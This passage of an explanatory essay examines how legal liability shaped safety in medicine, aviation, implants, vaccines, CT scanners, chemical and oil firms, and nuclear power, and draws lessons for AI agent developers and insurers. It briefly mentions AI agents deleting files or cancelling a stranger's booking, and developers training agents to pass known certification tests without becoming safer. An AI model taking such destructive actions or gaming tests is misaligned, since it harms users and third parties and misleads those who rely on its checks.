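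The same article lists other causes. Jeffrey Cooper published research on anaesthetic errors in the late 1970s, and in 1982 an ABC television documentary warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. Anaesthetists set up a safety foundation, and manufacturers began selling practical pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a clip on the finger. The Closed Claims Project can't have inspired the Harvard guidelines, because it didn't publish its main findings on breathing injuries until 1990.

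Anaesthesia almost certainly became much safer, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from liability, and better equipment and training might have brought much of it anyway. Supporters often say that deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of policies meant to reduce litigation, repeats the figures but notes that no statistical test accompanied them. Claims files leave out the operations that went well, so researchers can use them to find causes of injury but not to measure how often injuries happen.

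### Why the studies seem to conflict

Researchers disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Heart studies mostly counted deaths, which depend largely on how ill the patient was, while Zabinski and Black counted injuries that hospital staff can often prevent.

Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2018) argue that lower malpractice pressure reduces spending on patients with good access to care but increases it for those with poor access. Their results for C-sections fit this pattern. These opposite effects could nearly cancel out in a study that averages the two groups.

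The kind of legal change also matters. A cap reduces how much a doctor's insurer pays but still leaves the doctor exposed to a lawsuit, which may be why military immunity reduced testing more clearly than caps did. Other reforms change the standards doctors must meet. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found that quality may improve when a state starts holding doctors to higher clinical standards. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the gains came in areas where care had been poor. Telling doctors more clearly what they must do may improve care more than increasing the penalty for a mistake.

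The threat of damages is also only loosely connected to how careful a doctor is. Kessler cites research showing that only one in fifteen patients injured by negligence receives compensation, and that five-sixths of compensated cases had no evidence of negligence. Insurers rarely raise a doctor's premium after a claim, because one doctor has too few claims to reveal much about their skill. A careful doctor therefore pays about the same premium as a careless one in the same area, and both may conclude that lawsuits are mostly bad luck.

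Malpractice law could make doctors more cautious without making them much safer. A doctor who believes that lawsuits are almost random has little reason to improve their technique, but ordering another scan still gives them evidence to show a jury. The threat of damages can also do little to prevent mistakes that are momentary lapses.

### What carries over to AI agents

A doctor decides case by case, often in a hurry, while a developer deliberately chooses one set of permissions and confirmation rules for millions of tasks. The developer can also run the same tasks under different settings and compare the results. Liability should therefore influence an agent's default settings more easily than it prevents a surgeon's slip.

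Scale also makes the legal threat more predictable. About 31% of American doctors have been sued for malpractice, and more than 70% of suits end without a payment, according to figures that Courtemanche and Garuccio cite. A developer whose agent caused 100 harms a year would pay about seven claims a year even if only one victim in fifteen collected. Those payments would be regular, but in the earlier example with three designs they would still total too little to make confirmations worthwhile for the developer.

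Overreactions also do more harm at scale. A doctor who panics after a lawsuit orders unnecessary tests only for their own patients, while a developer might add a confirmation to every task. If each confirmation takes five seconds, a million of them would take nearly 1,400 hours of users' time.

Agents cause harm mostly by taking a wrong action, such as deleting a file or cancelling a stranger's booking, and developers earn money when agents finish tasks. In both respects, an agent's bold action resembles a C-section more than a scan. The birth studies therefore suggest that shielding developers from liability could make agents bolder. Approval prompts are closer to the scan, because they provide evidence of care and much of the burden falls on other people. But developers have more reason to limit prompts than many doctors have to limit tests, because annoyed users can switch to a competitor,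 while doctors are often paid for extra tests.

Large developers resemble hospitals more than individual doctors. Hospitals often pay claims themselves or pay premiums that reflect their own record, and they can change how all their staff work. Mello and colleagues, like Sage and Underhill, therefore favour making hospitals, rather than individual doctors, primarily responsible. This is encouraging for developer liability, but there is little evidence on how liability affects organisations. Of two nursing-home studies in the JAMA review, one found no link between a home's past claims and nine measures of quality. The other found only a slightly higher share of registered nurses where claims were more frequent.

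Currie and MacLeod's result also matters for how to divide liability between companies. The EU's product liability directive makes the maker of an agent and the maker of the model inside it jointly and severally liable. This protects victims, but if companies behave like the doctors in the birth study, each may take less care when it might have to pay for the other's mistakes. Companies can reduce this problem with contracts that require the careless one to repay the other, as doctors and hospitals could also do in principle.

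Agent developers could copy the Closed Claims Project more easily than the rest of malpractice law. Agents can keep detailed logs, which would often show the cause of a failure better than a hospital file does. But a developer normally sees only its own incidents, and confidential settlements may hide them from everyone else. An insurer, regulator or other body with access to claims against many developers would have to collect them and publish what went wrong.

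## What happened to products when makers' liability rose or fell?

Manufacturers resemble AI developers more closely than individual doctors do. In the United States, makers of light aircraft, medical implants and vaccines faced a surge of lawsuits, and Congress then limited claims against them or their suppliers. Makers of CT scanners faced a scandal over radiation doses but won in court, which helps to separate the effect of publicity from that of liability.

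### Light aircraft

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. General aviation covers all civil flying except the airlines, and most of its aircraft are small propeller planes.

Cessna stopped selling single-engine propeller planes in 1986, and Piper, another planemaker, went bankrupt in 1991. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits. A well-kept plane can fly for 50 years, and until 1994 people could sue its maker over a crash no matter how old the plane was. *Planes, claims and automobiles* (Works in Progress, 2022) reports that the industry paid $24m in claims in 1977 and more than $200m in 1985.

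Lawsuits were probably only part of the reason plane shipments fell. The sharp decline began in 1980, several years before insurance costs jumped, when fuel had become expensive and the country was in recession. Spending on private boats also fell by 66% between 1979 and 1982, which suggests that people were giving up costly hobbies in general. A tax change raised the effective price of a new plane by about 10%, and the boom of the late 1970s had left plenty of cheap used ones.

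The industry's best-known figure, a liability insurance cost of $70,000 for each plane delivered in 1985, is also misleading because most of that insurance covered planes already in use. If a company with 50,000 planes in use goes from selling 5,000 a year to 500, its insurance cost per new plane rises about tenfold even if nobody sues more often.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended makers' liability for most accidents in planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. Each replacement part has its own 18-year limit. People who were not aboard, such as a homeowner whose roof the plane hits, can still sue.

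Lawsuits then dropped and shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. But the average price of a new piston-engined plane rose 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. The experts GAO consulted rated the Act the main reason for the recovery in manufacturing, followed by the strong economy and new schemes for sharing business aircraft.

### Why accidents fell when owners could no longer sue

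Compensation can weaken a victim's reason to take care, as with the gym and its booking system. If a crash causes a plane's owner a loss of L and the maker pays a share s of it, preventing the crash saves the owner only (1 − s)L.

Suppose a crash would cost an owner's family $1m, and an extra $1,500 inspection each year would cut the annual chance of a crash by 1 in 500. The inspection prevents $2,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But if the family expects to recover half its loss from the maker, the inspection saves the family only $1,000 on average, and the owner may skip it. Economists call this tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay moral hazard.

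Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used the 18-year limit to test this idea. A maker can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents at that age has to come from the people who fly and maintain it. The main result was that a plane's chance of having an accident fell by about 13.6% once its maker's liability ended, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

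Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper, which followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003, put the fall at about 11%. It also reports several checks:

| Comparison | Change in the chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over and under 18, before and after the Act | Down 11% |
| Planes that turned 18 after the Act | Down 12% |
| Planes aged 17 and 19 only | Down about 15%, but not statistically significant |
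| Planes over and under 18, with a pretend law in 1987 | No significant change |

Owners and pilots seem to have taken more precautions after the Act. The share of older planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low level. To measure other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, because the pilots in those accidents should be fairly typical. After the Act, pilots of older planes in these accidents were more likely to have filed a flight plan, fastened their seat belts and had the plane inspected in the past year.

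This is good evidence that liability can make users less careful, but the benefit of reducing liability is hard to measure. The study counts accidents per plane, so a plane that stays in its hangar looks safer, and the flights its owner gave up aren't counted. The two versions of the study also differ on which accidents fell. In the working paper, the whole fall came from minor accidents, which were only 12% of the total, so almost all of them would have had to disappear. Helland and Tabarrok thought that drop was too large to trust. The published version reports falls in both minor and major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure.

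Mechanics may also deserve some of the credit. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the Act moved some liability from aircraft makers to other businesses, especially maintenance firms. A mechanic who expects to be the main defendant has reason to inspect more thoroughly.

The study can't show whether manufacturers design less safely when they face less liability, because it compares planes whose designs were already fixed. The Act probably changed the incentive to design safely only slightly, since manufacturers can still be sued over each new plane for 18 years.

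Liability may also have caused accidents by keeping old planes in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They argue that this cut sales of new planes by 90% and left an older fleet, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% in the following years. Higher prices also led some buyers to build their own planes, which crash more often. If fuel prices, taxes and the glut of used planes caused much of the fall in sales, liability caused fewer of the extra accidents. But the mechanism is plausible, and liability could similarly lead a developer to delay a safer AI agent while customers keep using the old one.

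The result for pilots doesn't carry over easily to users of AI agents. A pilot who makes a mistake may die of it, and pilot error causes more than two-thirds of accidents in general aviation. But Andrew, the user in the booking case, lost nothing when his agent cancelled a stranger's place. If developers no longer had to compensate users, users might guard their own files better but would have no new reason to protect other people.

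### The suppliers who left medical implants

In the 1980s, Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. Regulators had approved it and surgeons liked it, but after several years it began to break up inside patients. Lawsuits bankrupted Vitek in June 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars from the product in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending the suits took ten years and cost more than $40m. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced a similar wave of suits.

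DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Implants brought these companies so little revenue that leaving the market was cheaper than working out which customers were safe.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had caused the lawsuits, so the implants they studied were products such as artificial hips and heart valves. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, and the gap widened as more suppliers left.

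Other things could have caused the fall, and Galasso and Luo checked several of them:

| Possible cause | What they looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients became afraid of implants | The number of implant operations | No significant drop |
| Implant makers feared being sued themselves | Patents by foreign makers, who faced similar suits in America but could buy materials elsewhere | American makers' patents fell more |
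| Companies moved their research to other devices | The same comparison without companies that worked on both | A similar fall |
| Companies kept inventing but patented less | Requests to regulators to approve new high-risk devices | Implant requests fell by about half |

The foreign comparison is the most persuasive because it separates the effect of a materials shortage from the effects of everything else that made implants unattractive. The suppliers' own research didn't decline. Patents for the plastics and silicones used in implants held steady because the suppliers sold these materials mainly to other industries.

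Patents fell at every level of quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them, so suppliers' withdrawal didn't remove only the worst ideas. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1bn a year. Some of the lost implants might have been dangerous, though, and the estimate doesn't fully count the benefit of avoiding the injuries they would have caused.

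Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects a supplier of raw materials or basic components unless the supplier helped to design, test or make the implant, or the material itself was defective. American courts had already followed much the same principle, which is why DuPont kept winning. The Act mainly helped suppliers by letting them get out of a case before they had spent millions on lawyers.

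Within four or five years of the Act, implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant makers had also found new materials and promised to cover their suppliers' legal costs. Patents didn't rise above that earlier level, so companies apparently never made up for the patents lost during the decline.

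Like DuPont, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model sells the same input to thousands of businesses, knows little about what most of them do with it, and has more money than they do. In the Brookings article *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, Galasso and Luo warn that such suppliers might refuse to serve risky but valuable uses of AI. The EU's rule of joint and several liability for the makers of defective models could encourage such refusals. But agents are a large part of an AI company's business, whereas implants were a tiny part of DuPont's. A model developer would be more likely to ban a few dangerous uses, such as controlling medical equipment, than to give up on agents.

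Protecting suppliers from all liability has a drawback too, because it leaves them no reason to charge careless customers more or turn them away. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest when the supplier can't tell which customers are careless. AI companies can often tell more easily than a plastics manufacturer, since they run the model themselves and can see how customers use it.

### Vaccines and the 1986 compensation fund

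In the early 1980s, a growing number of American parents sued the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP), which they blamed for brain damage in their children. The US Supreme Court described the crisis in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families filed nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. The list price of a dose rose from less than 40 cents in 1982 to more than $11 in 1986.

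The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund that pays people injured by certain vaccines. Brookings explains that a tax on every dose finances the fund. Families have to apply to it before they can sue. They don't need to prove that the maker was careless or the vaccine defective, and if a listed injury appears within a set time, the fund presumes that the vaccine caused it. Families can reject the fund's decision and go to court, but the Act blocks most claims there. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act blocks every claim that a maker should have designed its vaccine differently.

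The Act probably prevented a worse shortage, since Lederle might otherwise have left too. The price of DTP stayed far above its old level, partly because of the new tax. Supply also remained fragile for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Several childhood vaccines ran short between 2000 and 2002, after Wyeth stopped making its tetanus and DTP-type vaccines.

Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who linked three policies that favoured existing vaccines to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. One was the 1986 Act, which protected makers from lawsuits. The other two raised demand by recommending a vaccine for all infants and paying for older people to get another, so the combined figure doesn't show how much the protection from lawsuits contributed to the increase.

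The effect on safety is unclear. In the 1990s, after makers had lost most of their liability, American doctors switched to a new whooping-cough vaccine that causes fewer fevers and seizures, though its protection fades sooner. The switch shows that safer designs can arrive without the threat of damages. But Japan had introduced such a vaccine in 1981, so neither American lawsuits nor the American fund contributed much to its invention. Because the Act covered the whole country at once, researchers have no comparison group of similar vaccines under the old rules.

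Later research mostly failed to confirm that DTP caused lasting brain damage. If it didn't, many of the lawsuits punished makers for harm that no redesign could have prevented. Developers of AI agents could be wrongly blamed in the same way, because an agent may have been active in an account when something went wrong without having caused it.

A fund compensates victims more reliably than lawsuits do, but it gives makers a weaker incentive to make their products safer. The vaccine tax is now 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a maker that halves its vaccine's side effects pays the same tax. A similar fund for AI agents could avoid this problem by charging each developer according to its record of harm. Regulators partly make up for the weak incentive by testing vaccines before sale and tracking injuries afterwards, and a fund for agents would need comparable oversight.

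### The CT scanner scandal

A computed tomography (CT) scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a picture of the inside of the body. In October 2009, Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans, after staff changed a scanner's settings. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles about medical radiation over the next two years.

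Federal regulators eventually learned of about 385 patients at six hospitals. The regulators concluded that GE and Toshiba, which made the scanners, had not broken their rules, because the machines would have been safe if hospitals had used them as instructed. Brookings reports that the courts cleared the manufacturers too.

The manufacturers nevertheless put much more effort into safety. Galasso and Luo (*Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, 2019) compared eight categories of patents for limiting radiation with 132 categories covering other features of the same kinds of device. After 2010, companies filed about 3.4 patents a year in each safety category, about 110% more than the 1.6 that the earlier pattern implied. When they used other medical devices as the comparison, the estimated increase fell to between 36% and 87%.

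Some of the changes were simple, such as displaying the dose and sounding an alert when it was too high. Others required producing the image differently. Scanner makers had long known of a technique that starts from a rough guess of the image and improves it step by step. It can cut the dose by up to 90%, but in the 1970s it took 45 minutes to produce one slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even with modern computers it was slower, and radiologists needed about three months to get used to the smoother images. After the scandal, all the big manufacturers invested in the technique.

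Galasso and Luo attribute this to customers, who had previously asked mainly for sharper images. High-radiation scans fell by about 20% relative to low-radiation ones, and hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. A general loss of interest in scanning would not explain why hospitals bought more new scanners but used them less.

They doubt that manufacturers acted out of fear of their own liability. Regulators and the industry's standards asked only for displays and alerts, so a company worried about lawsuits could have stopped there. This argument is somewhat incomplete, since an American company can meet a standard and still lose in court. But the manufacturers did win, and they kept investing in lower doses for years afterwards.

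Liability could still have played a part through the hospitals, which do have to pay for overdoses. That gives them a reason to pay extra for safeguards, just as a deployer has when it is liable for its agent's mistakes.

### Does liability encourage research or discourage it?

In a 1993 study, Viscusi and Moore examined this question across many industries, using data on large American manufacturers from 1980 to 1984. According to Galasso and Luo's summary, companies with higher liability insurance costs spent a larger share of their revenue on research when those costs were low or moderate, but the relationship reversed when the costs were very high. The link was mainly with research on products rather than manufacturing methods, which fits the idea that companies were redesigning products to make them safer.

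This was a comparison between companies, so it can't prove that liability caused the research. A company that makes complicated machinery may have both high insurance costs and a large research budget for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Research spending also doesn't measure how many injuries a company prevented.

A later study comes closer to showing cause and effect. Galasso and Luo looked at American states that capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases between 1985 and 2005. Patents for medical devices fell by about 15% in those states, and fell most in the fields where patients sued doctors most often. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits seem to have wanted fewer devices that help prevent mistakes, so device makers patented fewer of them. The most valuable patents didn't decline, however, so patients probably lost less than one would expect from a 15% fall.

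Lawsuits against the makers themselves can have a different effect. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after a lawsuit over a medical device, both the company sued and other makers of the same type of device launched fewer new products, though their patenting didn't slow down. They apparently kept doing research but became more cautious about what they sold.

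The implant suppliers are an extreme case of Viscusi and Moore's high-cost group. DuPont's legal bills were thousands of times what it had earned from jaw implants, so no improvement to its plastic could have made the business worthwhile. When legal costs are a modest share of revenue, a company can gain more by making its product safer than by abandoning it. Legal costs are probably a modest share of revenue for most AI agents today, but they may not be for an agent that brings in a low subscription fee and can cause a very large loss.

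### Is product liability worth what it costs?

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that, for many widely sold products, liability isn't worth its cost. They accept that it can make products safer, make prices reflect risk and compensate victims. But companies that sell dangerous products already lose customers, regulators already set safety standards, and victims often have health or life insurance. Liability adds only the benefits that these don't already provide, and its administrative costs are high.

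Polinsky and Shavell doubt that lawsuits over products such as cars and planes prevent enough harm to justify their cost. They point to studies of light aircraft, cars and the DTP vaccine that found no clear effect of liability on safety. Suppose victims of a product receive $100m a year through the courts and the lawsuits cost another $100m. If insurers would otherwise have paid the victims, the lawsuits have to prevent at least $100m of harm a year to be worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell see a stronger case for liability where customers know little about the risks and regulation is weak.

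The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a few studies of three industries are far too little evidence for giving up such a large part of the law, especially when the studies could easily have missed a real effect. They also object to treating markets and regulators as substitutes for lawsuits. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, which can alert customers, journalists and regulators. And insurance often doesn't cover lost wages or pain.

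They disagree more deeply about what the law is for. Goldberg and Zipursky hold that a person wrongfully injured by a company has a right to hold it accountable in court. On this view, a family that has lost a child to a defective product has a good claim even if the lawsuit makes no future product safer. Polinsky and Shavell compare costs and benefits without considering that right.

The later research supports Polinsky and Shavell on some points. Small planes had fewer accidents after their makers' liability ended, and scanner makers reduced radiation after winning in court. But pilots know a lot about the risks of flying, and federal agencies certify both pilots and planes. Hospitals are expert buyers too, and regulators have to clear scanners for sale. Most users of AI agents have no such expertise, and no regulator certifies an agent before its release.

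Their argument is even weaker for third parties, whom market pressure protects least. Goldberg and Zipursky's point about documents also matters more for agents than for planes, because investigators can examine a plane's wreckage without the manufacturer's help, while the record of what an agent did is usually on its developer's servers.

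## What if the firm cannot pay, or someone else pays for it?

Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied five cents' worth of plastic for faulty jaw implants, because the implants' maker, Vitek, was bankrupt. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Its owners have less reason to prevent that harm because they usually can't lose more than they invested.

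Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10bn of harm, and a precaution costing $2m a year would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $5m of harm a year on average, so it is worth buying. But a developer worth $1bn can't lose more than $1bn. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer only $0.5m a year on average, so the developer doesn't buy it.

A clear negligence standard would do a little better, because a developer that takes the precaution then owes nothing at all.

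| Developer's assets | Yearly saving, strict liability | Yearly saving, clear negligence standard | Does it buy the $2m precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $0.5m | $1m | No |
| $3bn | $1.5m | $3m | Only under negligence |
| $10bn | $5m | $10m | Yes |

Even the largest AI developers might be unable to pay for a disaster, because much of their value rests on investors' hope of future profit, which could vanish afterward. Many agents also come from small companies that build software around somebody else's model, and a rich developer can put a risky agent into a subsidiary that owns very little.

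### Chemical spills and small firms

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. Both companies discharged Kepone illegally into a river. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8m in 1975, but it was worth only $32 by then and never paid.

In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) tell this story and test whether it is typical. They counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants in each American state from 1987 to 1995. Over those years, the number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous sites rose from 27 to 40, while the others required proof of negligence.

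States with serious spills are more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison of states with and without it would be misleading. Alberini and Austin therefore estimated how likely each state was to adopt it, given its industry, politics and past spills, and used that estimate in place of the actual law. Strict liability appeared to make spills less serious only after this adjustment, so the result is less secure than one that shows up in the raw figures.

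Small firms seem to have responded differently. Alberini and Austin's *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* found that small firms caused a disproportionate number of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills in strict-liability states. One explanation is that large companies pass dangerous work to small ones that can't pay damages. The later version of the first paper, Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown under strict liability. Any large companies that passed on dangerous work may have given it to small firms that already existed.

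The data cover whole states, so they can't show who passed work to whom. Alberini and Austin also had no figures on companies' assets, so in the 1999 paper they defined a small plant as one with fewer than 20 employees. Employee count would be a poor measure for AI, since a company with 15 employees can run agents for thousands of customers.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

Better evidence comes from a change in the law on parent companies. American law can make a polluter pay to clean up a toxic site even after the site has closed. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about when a parent company had to pay for a site polluted by a subsidiary that couldn't pay. Some made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. Others required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader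 tests, which gave parents in about half the country more protection.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, and they compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

Plants whose parents gained protection put about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years than the others did. They made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes, but didn't measurably increase production or employment. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as one would expect if parents cared less about bills their subsidiaries couldn't pay.

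This is strong evidence that shielding a parent company from liability leads to less care, because the court changed the rule for only some plants. The effect was modest, perhaps because separate rules still governed waste at working plants. Far fewer such rules apply to AI agents, so a developer that moved a risky agent into a subsidiary might cut its precautions by more.

### Oil producers that had to buy a bond

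When an oil company goes bankrupt, it may leave behind "orphan" wells that the state has to plug. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to have a bond or similar cover, so that money would be available even if the producer failed. The requirement took effect for each company when it renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when to comply.

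Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this staggered start to measure the effect on companies and the environment. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* gives these figures:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry | 16.5% in the year before, 28.3% in the year the rule took effect |
| Largest fifth leaving | 7.0% before, 7.1% in that year |
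| Output of the smallest four-fifths | Down about 5% |
| Wells orphaned by departing companies | From about 16 a month to about 3 |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 23% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) | Down about 69% |

Some of the fall in blowouts may have had other causes. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank to 51%. He also couldn't reliably match blowouts to particular companies. The evidence on orphan wells and departures is more convincing, because both changed sharply when the rule took effect and the departures were concentrated among small producers.

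Bond sellers in Texas charged oil companies more if they had poor safety records or little money, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Some small producers became safer, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records, so the state's oil output fell little.

A bond has to keep covering an asset's risks when the asset changes owner. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that American companies often transfer oil and gas wells that earn little, especially to companies with lower revenues. The transferred wells produce similar amounts afterwards but are less likely to be plugged. A developer could likewise sell an old agent, along with liability for future claims, to a company with almost no assets.

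### How insurance can weaken or restore the incentive

If the law required the developer in the first example to insure against the full $10bn, the premium without the precaution would be $10m a year, leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the precaution was in place, it would charge the same either way. The developer would then save nothing by taking the precaution, so it would have even less reason to take it than it had without insurance.

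If the insurer can check that a developer has taken the precaution, it lowers that developer's premium to $5m. The precaution costs $2m and saves the developer $5m in premiums, which equals the harm it prevents. Victims can also collect their damages.

Few developers would buy this much cover voluntarily. Without insurance, a developer worth $1bn loses only $1m a year on average, so it has little reason to pay $10m to protect everyone else. It might insure just its own $1bn, but the discount for the precaution would then be only $0.5m.

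Doctors' malpractice premiums barely reflect how careful they are, whereas Texas bond sellers could look at a company's past violations. But past accidents reveal very little about the risk of rare disasters. A developer with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of disaster has a 99.0% chance of going ten years without one, and a developer with half that risk has a 99.5% chance. An insurer could hardly tell them apart by their claims, so it would have to inspect permissions, tests and logs, and know which of these affect the risk.

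### What insurers did about AI in 2025 and 2026

Many ordinary business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they might have covered AI-related losses by accident. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering executives' decisions and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any use or development of AI (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, followed with three optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that includes any trained system able to create "content or responses", including code. That definition would probably include most agents built on language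 models. If such an agent sent a delivery robot into a pedestrian, the robot's owner might have no cover.

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and it could often be unclear whether harm fits that description. If an employee makes a mistake after reading an AI summary, for example, the insurer and the firm might disagree about whether the exclusion applies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage.

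Nobody seems to know how common the exclusions are. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. But in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells evidence that would help insurers price it.

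Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers, by contrast, were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it. That still leaves a gap, because most cyber policies are written for security events such as hacks, and an agent can delete or expose data using access that the company gave it. Some insurers may not treat a costly decision as a cyber loss if the agent worked as designed.

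Insurers are also discussing exclusions for cases where a failure in one model harms many customers at once. The global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15bn in 2025, so a single $10bn disaster would equal about two-thirds of that.

An insurance exclusion doesn't necessarily make agents less safe. A company that uses an agent without insurance bears any loss itself, so it has a stronger reason to limit the agent's access or demand a safer product. But if the company can't pay, its victims lose the payment an insurer would have made and gain nothing in return.

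Several insurers, including Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover specifically for AI, against risks such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised, according to Claims Journal. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reports that CFC, a specialist insurer, began adding explicit AI cover to its policies in June and extended it to intellectual property in September.

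Other companies tie insurance to safety checks. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that customers could insure the agents' actions. The agents had first gone through 5,835 tests in 14 categories to earn the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's AIUC-1 certificate. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10m in October.

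No insurer or developer appears to have published a case in which an insurance policy's terms changed an agent's design. ElevenLabs reported that its agents were robust in the tests, but it did not report changing them to pass or to get a lower premium. Harbor would add a check around the agents without changing the developer's product. To show an effect like the one in Texas, an insurer would have to publish its premiums, the safeguards that developers added, and the harm that followed.

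A certificate can also encourage defensive design. A developer might train an agent to pass the known tests without making it safer elsewhere, especially if the insurer has seen too few claims to notice the problem.

### The nuclear power model

The nuclear industry faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Private insurers wouldn't cover the worst possible accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit the industry's liability and guarantee some money for victims.

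The Act now creates two layers of cover. Each nuclear power site carries $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158m for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. Together, the two layers provide about $16bn. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider further compensation. After a very serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

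AI developers could form a similar pool. If ten of them each promised up to $1bn towards a disaster that any one of them caused, victims of the $10bn disaster would receive full compensation. But the $2m precaution would still save the developer that takes it only $0.5m a year, because each developer would pay a tenth of the bill no matter who was at fault.

The other nine would save $4.5m between them, so they have good reason to make the precaution a condition of membership and to check that everyone takes it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and pushes weak operators to improve. Shared liability gives operators one reason to support such a body, but they also feared that another accident would turn regulators and the public against all of them.

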